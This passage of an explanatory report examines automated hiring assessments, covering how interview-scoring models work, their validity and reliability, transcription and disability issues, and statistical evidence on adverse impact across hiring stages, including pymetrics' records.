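In training, the method looks for weights that bring the predictions close to expert ratings of past answers, but it also penalises large weights. More precisely, it minimises

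sum of (expert rating − predicted rating)² + λ × sum of (weights²)

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty protects against coincidences. Suppose that "kayak" appears in just three answers, which experts happened to rate 1.5 points above average, while "team" appears in 3,000 answers rated 0.3 points above average. For a single word considered on its own, the formula gives

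weight = total points above average ÷ (number of answers with the word + λ)

With no penalty, "kayak" gets a weight of 1.5 and "team" gets 0.3. If λ is 27, the weight for "kayak" falls to 4.5 ÷ 30 = 0.15, while the weight for "team" hardly changes, at 900 ÷ 3,027 = 0.297. The platform's developers can see from such weights which words raise a teamwork score, such as "team". The numbers in the RoBERTa vector are much harder to interpret.

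For the expert ratings, two or three people scored each answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert" and met regularly to keep their standards consistent. Avery and colleagues write that the model learned from more than 125,000 interviews, but their appendix calls these evaluations, so there may have been fewer applicants. The model gives each new answer one score for communication and another for the competency that the question targets, such as composure or adaptability. The final score, from 0 to 5, is the average of these scores.

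The most detailed validity figures for this kind of system come from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, a vendor of these systems. The study tested 15 scoring models that also used only text. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of the same competency. Across samples from five organisations, the correlation with job performance was 0.24.

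A correlation of 0.24 is useful but modest. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the top half of scores would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if people were picked at random. The true correlation across all applicants may be higher, because the researchers did not correct for effects such as restriction of range.

When people took an interview twice, their scores had an average correlation of 0.72. Liff and colleagues call this good, but it is well below the 0.90 minimum that Rhea and colleagues applied. According to the earlier table, a correlation of 0.72 would change the result for about a quarter of applicants at a middle cut-off. The comparison is a little unfair to the interview models, because people give different answers on different days, whereas Crystal's scores changed even when the words stayed the same. But either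 kind of inconsistency can cause an applicant to be rejected on the basis of one interview.

Scores for different competencies had an average correlation of 0.58, so a report's separate scores for problem solving, composure and adaptability may largely reflect one general judgement of the answers.

### Why vendors stopped scoring faces

Earlier systems also measured facial movements in each recording. A model used these measurements, along with the applicant's words and voice, to estimate traits or likely performance. Critics objected that facial expressions had no proven connection with ability and that the software might work less well for some groups.

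HireVue, the best-known vendor to use facial analysis, announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped using it. It had made the change in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in the company's announcement, *Industry leadership*, that HireVue stopped because language analysis had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant predictive power.

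Public pressure mattered too. About a year before the announcement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's methods were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC (2021) reports that HireVue acknowledged the outcry and said that facial analysis "wasn't worth the concern". Both explanations can be true, since HireVue had little reason to defend a feature that added almost nothing to accuracy. EPIC also noted that HireVue would still analyse speech and intonation.

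By the time Liff and colleagues built their models, the company's researchers had left out voice as well. They cited studies that found adding non-verbal behaviour increased differences between groups, and that some facial-image models worked less well for people with darker skin. They also expected applicants to dislike having their faces and gestures scored. Aon has also said that its interview product does not score visual cues, because the technology is not advanced enough.

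Interview software that doesn't analyze faces can still score traits that are unfair to use. Aon's vidAssess-AI transcribes recorded answers and associates particular words and phrases with the traits in the ADEPT-15 questionnaire. If one of those traits is a poor basis for rejecting autistic applicants in the questionnaire, it is an equally poor basis in an interview.

### Live interviews and scoring by language models

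In a live AI interview, the software can respond to what the applicant says. The platform micro1, where Aka and colleagues ran their experiments, draws up a list of skills and an interview plan from the employer's job description. The AI asks an opening question about each skill, then generates follow-up questions to test how well the applicant understands it.

A large language model then grades the transcript and, for technical jobs, the applicant's code. For each skill, it chooses one of four levels: Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter receives these grades, an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from the automated check for cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters usually don't open the link, so they rely on the AI's summary.

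Unlike the ridge regression, this method doesn't require thousands of expert ratings for each new skill, because the vendor can describe the skill to the language model in writing. The vendor can therefore easily produce an assessment for almost any job, but there is no list of weights to inspect. A change in the instructions or the underlying model could also change the scores. Micro1 keeps its instructions and its method of combining grades private.

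To check the grades, an independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and judged whether the applicant had shown any proficiency in each skill. The expert agreed with the AI 96.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the AI can recognise somebody who knows nothing about a skill, though agreement can also be high because one answer is much more common. If 90% of the judgements should be "some proficiency", a grader who always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time. More importantly, the check did not test whether the AI could tell Junior from Mid-level, although passing the frontend interview depended on that distinction.

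Aka and colleagues also examined 4,372 past candidates who had completed both an AI interview and a final interview with a human. They trained models to predict who had passed the human interview, then measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen candidate who passed above a randomly chosen one who failed. For junior roles, adding the AI report raised this rate from 62% to 79%. For other roles, where résumés contain more information, it rose from 78% to 86%. The reports helped predict the human interviewer's decision, but the data did not include job performance.

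Language models can also grade written answers. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people answered 12 questions in writing, and a language model scored their collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The four scores were substantially correlated, much as in HireVue's older models, so newer technology has not made it easy to separate one competency from another.

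### Errors in the transcript

A system that scores only words depends on an accurate transcript. Researchers measure transcription accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If an applicant says "I led a team of five" and the transcript reads "I let a teen of five", two of the six words are wrong, so the error rate is 33%. The mistakes also remove the word "team", which might have raised the applicant's score.

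Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether this leads to biased interview scores. They used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, and produced five transcripts of each, one by humans and four by software. They then trained and tested scoring models on these transcripts. The commercial services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's first language, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores.

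A score draws on hundreds of words, so a few random errors may have little effect on the total. This result is the best available evidence that a worse transcript does not necessarily mean a worse score, but it comes from mock interviews and does not cover deaf speakers. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which several systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, ten times the error rate for other people. At that rate, the transcript may contain too little of an answer to score.

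Transcription errors can also influence human reviewers, who may watch recordings with automatic subtitles. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. Ratings fell by the same amount for speakers with standard American accents and those with other accents. But the paper cites earlier research in which video interview software made more mistakes with non-standard accents, so errors would lower those speakers' ratings more often.

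Software may also give a score when it should give none. Rhea and colleagues report that the journalist Hilke Schellmann, a co-author of their audit, tested an automated phone interview that rated "English competency". It produced ratings even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese. A sensible safeguard would be to send any recording with an unreliable transcript to a person instead of scoring it.

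### Disability and accommodation

An accommodation is a change that lets a disabled person take part fairly, such as captions, extra time or a different kind of test. A complaint the ACLU filed in March 2025 against HireVue and the software company Intuit shows how providing accommodations can go wrong. The ACLU filed it for D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit over several tax seasons and led a team that supported about 400 colleagues. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview.

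According to the complaint, some of the spoken instructions and questions had no subtitles. D.K. had asked for captions typed by a trained person, which are more accurate than automatic ones, but Intuit did not provide them. She didn't get the job and was told in her feedback to "practice active listening". She had already warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants.

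These allegations concern two separate problems. The missing captions would have been a barrier no matter who evaluated the answers. The claim that speech-recognition errors lowered her score is less direct, because the ACLU infers it from research on other systems and from the wording of the feedback. The ACLU also has one piece of evidence from her own work. Intuit had used software to measure how closely she followed scripts on customer calls, and she and her manager concluded that her result was low because the software failed to recognise her speech. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

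Captions and extra time help when a test's format keeps applicants from showing their ability, but they do little when the test measures the disability itself. An autistic applicant may have no difficulty reading ADEPT-15's statements or finishing on time, but still get a lower score for answering honestly. The employer would then have to stop scoring the trait or offer another way to show ability.

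Applicants must also know that they need to ask. The ACLU's complaint about Aon quotes a guide for candidates that says online assessments have "no possibility of bias". The guide later mentions special arrangements, but the examples it gives are for visual and motor impairments. Intuit's invitation to D.K. gave a contact for technical support but no information about accommodations. She knew how to request captions only because she already worked at Intuit, and she did not ask to skip the interview because she feared it would harm her chances.

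Before the complaint about Aon, the ACLU had filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer that used ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge. It filed them on behalf of the autistic applicant, who is also biracial. Another rejected applicant, Jones, makes similar claims about racial and disability disparities in *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025). The complaints describe plausible ways the tests could do harm, but they don't establish how many disabled applicants the tests have wrongly rejected. Few employers or vendors have the data to show this, because many applicants never disclose a disability.

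### When applicants use AI to answer

Applicants can now have a chatbot write their answers. This is easiest on a written test, but a recorded interview also gives them time to generate an answer and read it aloud. If the software scores only the transcript, the same words get the same score whether the applicant thought of them or read them from a screen. There were good reasons to drop face and voice analysis, but doing so also removed some cues that might have revealed the difference. Paired personality statements offer limited protection because an applicant can give a chatbot the job description and ask which statement an employer would prefer.

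Jobseekers exaggerated before chatbots existed. Aka and colleagues cite survey evidence that 60% admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack, and write that language models are now making résumés more alike. AI help also makes polished answers easier to produce, so a high score is weaker evidence that an applicant is suitable. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants could do the job well. An interview passes 40 of them and 10 of the other 50, so 80% of those who pass are suitable. Now suppose that half of the unsuitable applicants use a chatbot and pass as often as the suitable ones do. The interview then passes 25 unsuitable people instead of 10, and the suitable share falls to 62%. A validity study from before chatbots would still show 80%.

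Whether this makes the score wrong depends on what the employer wants to know. A good answer produced with AI may be fair evidence of how applicants will work if the job involves using the same tools every day, but it is poor evidence of how they handle a difficult customer face to face. If some applicants use AI while others avoid it because they believe it is forbidden, the score partly measures willingness to break the rules.

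A live interview makes outside help harder to use because the applicant must answer unexpected follow-up questions, but software can suggest replies in real time. Platforms such as micro1 therefore add an automated check for cheating, which can itself be wrong. If 20 of 200 applicants cheat, and the check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest applicants, it will flag 16 cheaters and 9 honest people. More than a third of those flagged would have done nothing wrong, and an employer who rejects them automatically will not discover the mistake.

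## Why do concerns about fairness concentrate on screening?

People who study hiring software tend to worry more about screening than about the other three stages. Their reasons support both the claim that screening does the most harm to disadvantaged groups and the separate claim that harm at this stage is the easiest to see and challenge. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger, because these groups can also lose out before anyone applies and after the invitation to interview, where the harm is harder to measure.

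### Most applicants get no further

Employers turn away most applicants at screening. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) used records from eight US technology firms, covering about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 posts. A typical post drew 233 applicants. About 36 got past screening, seven got past the first interview and two received offers. Of the 231 who received no offer, 197 (85%) did not get past screening.

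Public employers show the same pattern. Food Standards Scotland's *Appendix B* shows that 1,632 people applied to the food safety body from April 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 134 had interviews and 43 were successful, so 94% of the unsuccessful applicants never reached an interview. The Fast Stream, the British government's graduate programme, is more competitive. The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025) lists 72,691 applicants and 754 recommendations for appointment. The process starts with online tests, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

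These numbers show where applications end, not necessarily where unfairness arises. An employer with 233 applicants and two posts must turn away 231 people, however fairly it chooses. A mistake at screening also harms the applicant less, on average, than a later one. At the technology firms, two in 36 of those who passed screening got an offer, so a person wrongly screened out lost roughly a 6% chance of the job, compared with 29% for a person wrongly rejected at the first interview. If one in ten rejections at each step were a mistake, the lost chances would add up to about 1.1 offers at screening and 0.8 at the first interview. Screening does more harm in this example, but the difference in harm is much smaller than the difference in the number of rejections.

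### Strict cut-offs

A strict cut-off turns a modest difference in scores into a large difference in pass rates. In the earlier example of two groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation, the impact ratio fell from 0.87 at a cut-off that passed 90% of group A to 0.62 at one that passed half and 0.37 at one that passed 10%. The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end. The strictest cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above group A's average but 1.78 above group B's, so only 3.7% of group B passes.

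The ratio and the number of people affected rank the cut-offs differently. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the strict cut-off passes about 60 fewer people from group B than from group A, the middle one about 190 fewer, and the lenient one about 120 fewer. A regulator who looks only at ratios will worry most about the strict cut-off, although the middle one turns away the most additional people from group B.

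Later stages can be just as strict. The technology firms passed about 15% of applicants at screening, passed 19% of the remainder at the first interview, and made offers to 29% of those still left. If one group passed at these rates and another scored half a standard deviation lower at each stage, the impact ratios would be 0.42, 0.45 and 0.50. In practice, the score gap would probably narrow as low scorers left, if the interviews assessed the same qualities as the screen. Strictness is therefore a good reason to examine any competitive stage, including the interview.

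An automated assessment can also be a fairly lenient filter. Pymetrics recommended 58% of applicants on average. According to Fortune (2026), a recommendation only put an applicant in the pool that a human reviewed and did not guarantee an interview. People made the stricter choice afterwards.

### Small gaps multiply

A group's overall impact ratio is the product of its ratios at each step, so several small gaps can produce a large one. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply, and that group B passes each of three steps at 85% of group A's rate:

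| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass screening | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview | 200 | about 145 | 0.85 |
| Receive an offer | 100 | about 61 | 0.85 |

Each step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61. An auditor who checked only the screen would find no violation.

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. A ratio of 0.85 at the final step reduces group B's offers by the same proportion as a ratio of 0.85 at screening, even though screening involves far more people. Gaps can also offset each other. At Food Standards Scotland, 29 of the 625 applicants aged 16 to 29 attended an interview, compared with 35 of the 278 aged 40 to 49, a ratio of 0.37. Of those interviewed, 11 of the 29 younger applicants were successful, compared with 10 of the 35 older ones, a ratio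 of 1.33. Overall, the younger group's success rate was 0.49 times the older group's. The numbers are small, and younger applicants may have had less experience, but the counts at each stage show where the gap arose.

A single start-to-finish figure can't show which stage of hiring produced a gap. In 2025, according to the UK Civil Service, 1.3% of white applicants to the Fast Stream and 0.7% of ethnic minority applicants were recommended for appointment, a ratio of about 0.51. Ethnic minorities made up 43% of both the registrants and the applicants who gave their ethnicity, so the gap probably arose after people applied. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the gap came from the online tests and how much from the assessment centre near the end.

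### Rejections that nobody reviews

An interviewer may notice when an assessment recommends an unsuitable applicant, but nobody may notice when it rejects a suitable one, and the employer never finds out how that person would have performed.

Screening can leave no record of the candidates it rejects. *Applied and Filtered* describes a Barcelona employment agency whose staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, which returned matching profiles. The agency didn't know who was missing from the results, so it couldn't check whether searches left out some groups more often than others. Staff could also filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did.

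Adding a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Barcelona, one staff member drew up each shortlist from the search results, without written criteria or a record of the reasons. Rieke and Bogen also warn of automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. A recruiter who sees a low score beside a name may read the application less generously.

Screening software can reject applicants without anyone reviewing them, just as advertising software decides who sees a vacancy without anyone looking at the people it leaves out. Unreviewed rejection is a good reason for concern about automated screening in particular, because the people rejected have applied and may have spent an hour on tests.

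### Applicants seldom learn why

Rieke and Bogen point out that many jobseekers don't realise software has assessed them. Those who do know can't detect adverse impact from their own result, because detecting it takes results from many applicants. People taking an older written test could at least object to a particular question. Brookings notes that applicants taking newer assessments may not know how the software is evaluating them, and so have no reason to suspect a problem.

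Applicants sometimes get no feedback because of a measure meant to make screening fairer. Newcastle University tells its students that one stage of the Fast Stream, which can include questions about motivation, offers no individual feedback because the assessors receive anonymised answers. Anonymity guards against one kind of bias, but here it also prevents applicants from learning about mistakes.

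Uncorrected errors matter more when employers share a vendor. Stanford University (2026) reports that pymetrics applicants were rejected from every position more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. But secrecy alone doesn't make screening the worst stage. Interviewers often give no reason for a rejection either, though the applicant at least knows the questions. People who never saw an advertisement know the least, and Rieke and Bogen consider it difficult, if not impossible, for jobseekers to spot discriminatory patterns in online advertising.

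### Have vendors been most active here?

Brookings calls algorithmic screening "the most active area of development" in hiring, but does not count products by stage. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a broad survey of the research, instead describes sourcing as historically the stage where algorithms have been most prominent and best studied.

The 2019 vendor survey doesn't settle the matter, because Raghavan and colleagues did not classify the companies outside screening by hiring stage. The boundary between sourcing and screening is also unclear, because the same software can score CVs to find people worth contacting or to sort people who have already applied.

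Vendor activity is therefore a weak reason to single out screening. It better explains why the debate focuses on assessments. A distinct group of companies sold assessments and advertised them as fairer than human judgement, which gave researchers a reason to check those claims.

### Screening leaves numbers behind

An automated screen scores every applicant, applies the same cut-off to all of them and stores the results. It also handles enough people for reliable statistics. Suppose two groups of equal size are assessed for typical posts at the eight technology firms, and one passes at 80% of the other's rate. At screening, the gap would become statistically significant with about 1,700 applicants, the number who apply for seven or eight posts. At the final step, it would take about 780 finalists, or 111 posts with seven finalists each.

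Screening outcomes are easy to count only for those who hold the records. Bommasani and colleagues describe their work as the first independent large-scale empirical study of algorithmic hiring, and they could do it only because pymetrics shared its data. Even then, 52% of the applicants had no gender recorded and 60% had no race recorded. But the data did include scores and recommendations, while most employers could not provide a comparable record of an interviewer's impressions.

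Regulators have also focused on what can be measured. *Applied and Filtered* observes that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but not of the rest of the hiring process.

Research on human discrimination also focuses on the early part of hiring, for practical reasons. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, counted more than 100 field experiments on racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring. Only 13 continued to a job offer. The others stopped at the callback, the employer's invitation to an interview. Researchers can send out invented résumés cheaply, but an experiment that runs to the offer needs trained actors to attend interviews, which takes up a lot of employers' time. As a result, there is much less evidence about discrimination after the callback.

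### Before anyone applies

A screen can treat all applicants alike and still advance a very unequal group. Hilligoss, writing as a Harvard law student on the blog OnLabor, gives the example of Dolese Bros., a construction company in Oklahoma that advertised jobs on Facebook. About 20,000 people saw the advertisement, and 87% of them were men. Suppose that 1% of the men and women who saw it applied, or 174 men and 26 women. A screen that passed half of each group would have a perfect impact ratio of 1, but it would advance 87 men and 13 women.

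It is hard to say how unfair this advertisement was. More than 95% of construction workers are men, so women made up a larger share of the advertisement's audience than of the trade. Nobody knows how many of the women who missed it would have applied.

Other research gives clearer evidence that advertising platforms can skew who sees job advertisements. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker, which found that advertisements for careers in science and technology reached too few women, although the targeting was gender-neutral. Imana and colleagues showed in 2021 that a platform's optimisation can reproduce the gender divide between occupations, whatever audience the advertiser chooses.

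Job boards make similar choices. ZipRecruiter told employers that they would normally approve of one applicant in six, but that they would approve of one in three when its software prompted people similar to those they had already liked to apply. Rieke and Bogen think this is probably partly because the software shows the job less to everyone else. They also say a woman who often clicks on management jobs could see fewer of them than a similar man, because the software has learned that women like her tend to click on junior jobs.

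*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruitment platforms, where recruiters approach people directly. The study found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contact messages than other citizens.

Some people see a vacancy and decide not to apply. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite several studies in which women avoided jobs in male-dominated fields because they expected discrimination. Attempts to prevent this can backfire. *Does Information on Past Choices Affect Diversity in Hiring and Promotions?* (Flory, Leibbrandt and Stoddard) describes a 2015 experiment in which adding an "equal opportunity employer" statement to a job advertisement lowered the application rate among ethnic minorities.

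Even the best audit of a screen misses people who do not appear in the records. In Barcelona, residents aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the workforce but were absent from the agency's records. They may not have registered, staff may have excluded them from searches, or someone may have removed them from the data. Comparing pass rates would not have revealed their absence, because a group with no recorded applicants has no pass rate.

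### After the callback

The best evidence on the later stages is *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020), which combines 12 field experiments from the United States and Europe, covering more than 13,000 job applications. In each experiment, researchers sent actors from a majority and a minority group to apply for the same jobs with equivalent invented qualifications. They matched the actors on age, appearance and manner, and trained them to give similar answers. Actors who received a callback went to the interview, and the researchers recorded who got an offer.

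| Step | Majority applicants' advantage | Impact ratio for minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Application to callback | 53% more callbacks | 0.65 |
| Callback to offer | about 53% more offers | 0.65 |
| Application to offer | 145% more offers | 0.41 |

On average, discrimination was about as strong after the callback as before it. The overall ratio is close to 0.65 × 0.65 but not equal to it, because each figure is a separate average across the studies.

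The estimates are uncertain. Understanding Society's *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026) quotes the published 95% confidence interval for the overall advantage as 68% to 257% more offers. The 2018 draft, based on about 8,300 applications, put the advantage at 128%. Results also varied widely between experiments, and in one, Hispanic applicants received more offers than white applicants. In some experiments, a pair of actors continued only if both received a callback, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to the others. But callback discrimination in the 12 experiments was very similar to that in 65 others from the same countries that stopped at the callback, so the 12 do not seem unusual.

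Discrimination might be expected to be lower at the interview than at screening, because the most prejudiced employers would already have rejected minority applicants, and employers who rely on stereotypes for lack of information learn much more about a person by meeting them. Quillian and colleagues also give reasons to expect more discrimination at the interview. A face is a clearer sign of race than a name, meeting in person may bring stereotypes to mind, and the interviewer is often not the person who chose whom to invite. The published analysis found only a weak correlation (0.21) between discrimination before and after the callback, so choosing experiments or employers with a fair first stage would be a poor way to find a fair second stage.

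An earlier review by Zegers de Beijl had concluded that discrimination was highest at the start and then declined. Quillian and colleagues trace the disagreement to the method of counting. In their invented example, 100 pairs of applicants ask whether a job is still open. Employers encourage only the majority applicant in 20 pairs, only the minority applicant in five and both in 40. Of those 40 pairs, they later invite only the majority applicant in 10 and both applicants in another 10. Zegers de Beijl would divide the net number of pairs favouring the majority applicant by the original 100 at both steps, giving 15% at the first and 10% at the second. But only 40 pairs reach the second step, so the rate there is 25%. The impact ratios are 0.75 at the first step and 0.50 at the second. Any comparison based on the number of people rejected has the same bias towards the early stages.

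These experiments tested human employers, not automated assessments. They matter for automation because an employer can automate screening and leave the interview unchanged. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports a large experiment with résumés sent in 2016 and 2017. Callback gaps were wider where subjective judgement mattered more and narrower where advertisements announced standardised screening. If the same is true of later stages, discrimination is likely to continue in unstructured interviews.

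### Following real applicants through the stages

Few studies follow real applicants from beginning to end. *Applied and Filtered* comes closest, with about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Looking only at those totals, an auditor would have called the process fair between men and women. The shortlists show otherwise:

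| Type of vacancy | Men's shortlisting rate | Women's shortlisting rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.5% | 7.4% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 8.1% | 6.7% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.7% | 12.1% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Part of the gap arose even earlier. The agency matched women with vacancies that paid, on average, €1,147 a year less than those it matched with men, and the women's vacancies paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors. The data contain nothing about skills or experience, so the audit can't establish whether equally qualified women did worse, or separate the platform's effect from the staff's. The agency also didn't routinely find out what employers did with the shortlists, so the last stages are almost unexamined.

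Two studies of technology employers found racial and gender gaps at different stages of hiring. The trade publication HR Dive reports on a New York University study of 890,000 applicants to eight Silicon Valley firms from 2014 to 2018. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants were 8% to 13% less likely than white applicants to get a callback, while women were 9% to 10% more likely than men to get one. Flory and colleagues had data on every key stage of hiring in a technology division of a large US manufacturer. Among interviewees, non-white candidates were up to 21% less likely than white candidates to get an offer, and women were 12% to 14% more likely than men. Neither study compared matched applicants as the field experiments did, so differences in experience may explain part of the gaps. Even so, an audit that stopped at screening would have missed the manufacturer's racial gap in offers.

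Later decisions can also undo part of a change made at screening. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated a rule that puts equal numbers of men and women on every shortlist, for jobs where women were on average 31% of applicants. Women's share rose to 50% on the shortlist, then fell to 41% among those who passed the first interview, although the simulated managers held both sexes to the same standard. To fill half the shortlist from a smaller group, the software had to go further down its ranking of women. Managers who valued similar things to the software then tended to rate those women lower. In engineering and technical jobs, where managers and the software agreed more closely than average, women's share fell to 36%.

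Something similar happened at Facebook without an algorithm. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes how the company gave recruiters extra points when a candidate from an underrepresented group was hired. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned many of these candidates down. Many recruiters eventually went back to their old methods.

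### Most harm, or harm that is easiest to challenge?

| Stage | How a group can lose out | What an outsider could count with access to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Its members don't see the vacancy or decide not to apply | Who saw an advertisement, but not who would have applied |
| Screening | More of its members fall below a cut-off or fail a recruiter's review | Scores and pass rates for large numbers of applicants |
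| Interviewing | Interviewers rate its members lower | Pass rates for a few people per post, often with no record of the reasons |
| Selection | Its members get fewer offers or worse terms | Offers and pay, but very few cases per post |

The claim that screening does the most harm is unproven, because no study has measured harm at all four stages on the same scale for the same jobs. The field experiments found about as much racial discrimination after the callback as before it, and nobody can count the people who never apply. Selection can harm even the people who get the job. Fabris and colleagues warn that software which predicts whether a candidate will accept an offer can reinforce existing pay gaps, since groups with lower pay may accept lower offers.

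The best argument that automated screening does unusual harm is its scale. A prejudiced interviewer affects only the people they meet, while a flawed model affects everyone it scores, and pymetrics alone scored millions. But scale only shows how much harm a flawed model could do, and the actual harm also depends on how often models are flawed. Scale also makes faults easier to repair, because a vendor can correct one model more easily than an employer can change the habits of a thousand interviewers.

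Fairness concerns concentrate on screening partly because it is easier to investigate and challenge than interviews or advertising. A cut-off is a definite rule, its results are on record, and an investigator can rerun the software with a different rule to see who would have passed. US law also generally allows an applicant to challenge a single barrier even if the employer's final hiring figures are balanced. Investigating an interview would mean reconstructing what the interviewer thought of the conversation, and investigating an advertisement would require data that the platform holds. But rejected applicants usually can't see a screen's records, so a challenge often depends on whether the employer or vendor is required or willing to disclose them.

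## Do assessments in use pass some groups at lower rates?

Some do, at least for some jobs. The best evidence comes from pymetrics' records. In about one in ten of the positions that researchers could test, the assessments had an adverse impact on Black applicants, although the vendor's overall pass rates looked acceptable. The evidence on large language models is newer and less consistent. Several audits found that the models favour women and people with names associated with Black Americans, while others found the opposite. Most of what is known about these models comes from tests that researchers devised, not from actual hiring.

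### What pymetrics' records show

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They studied adverse impact and systemic rejection, where one person is rejected for every position they apply to. Pymetrics supplied the data and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

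Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The researchers then examined each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to a job, not to a vendor's whole business. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, with a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of at least 1.96.

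Testing hundreds of positions this way will produce some false alarms. To limit them, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups' true pass rates were equal). With 772 tests, the tenth-smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05 × 10/772, or about 0.0006, and the hundredth no more than 0.0065. The researchers then found the last result in the ranking that met its limit and accepted it and every result before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

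| Group | Overall pass rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

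The last column uses the corrected results. The 10.6% for Black applicants is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The uncorrected figures matter too, because a regulator investigating one employer would test only that employer's positions and would have less need to correct for testing hundreds of others.

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, an average of about 490 each. The average across all tested positions was at most 200. This difference is why a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of the applications. It may arise partly because the statistical test detects a gap more easily when there are more applicants.

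If Black applicants in these positions had passed at the rate of the most successful group at each position, the models would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320 applications, or about 25 points. These figures slightly overstate the typical gap, because the group that does best at a position sometimes comes first partly by luck.

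Differences between men and women were much smaller. Of the positions tested, 17 (1.75%) had adverse impact against women and one had adverse impact against men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure comes from comparing Black women with the most successful combination of race and sex, which makes a large gap easier to find.

Adverse impact against Black applicants was also more common in some occupations. After correction, it appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, 13.9% of business and finance positions, and 3.1% of sales positions. These figures are a rough guide, because each category contained between 48 and 115 tested positions and more than half of all tested positions had no occupation code.

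### How pooling hides a gap

A vendor's overall pass rates can look fair even if none of its individual models is. Suppose that one job passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another passes 40% of group A and 60% of group B. If 100 people from each group apply for each job, 100 of the 200 applicants in each group pass, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.67. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a similar example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

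Pooling can hide a gap even if the same group does worse in every job. This happens if that group applies more often for jobs that pass most people:

| | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 448 of 800 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 518 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.93 |

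Pooling can also hide a few jobs with low ratios among many with high ones. If nine of ten equally sized jobs have a ratio of 0.95 and the other has a ratio of 0.50, the pooled ratio is about 0.91.

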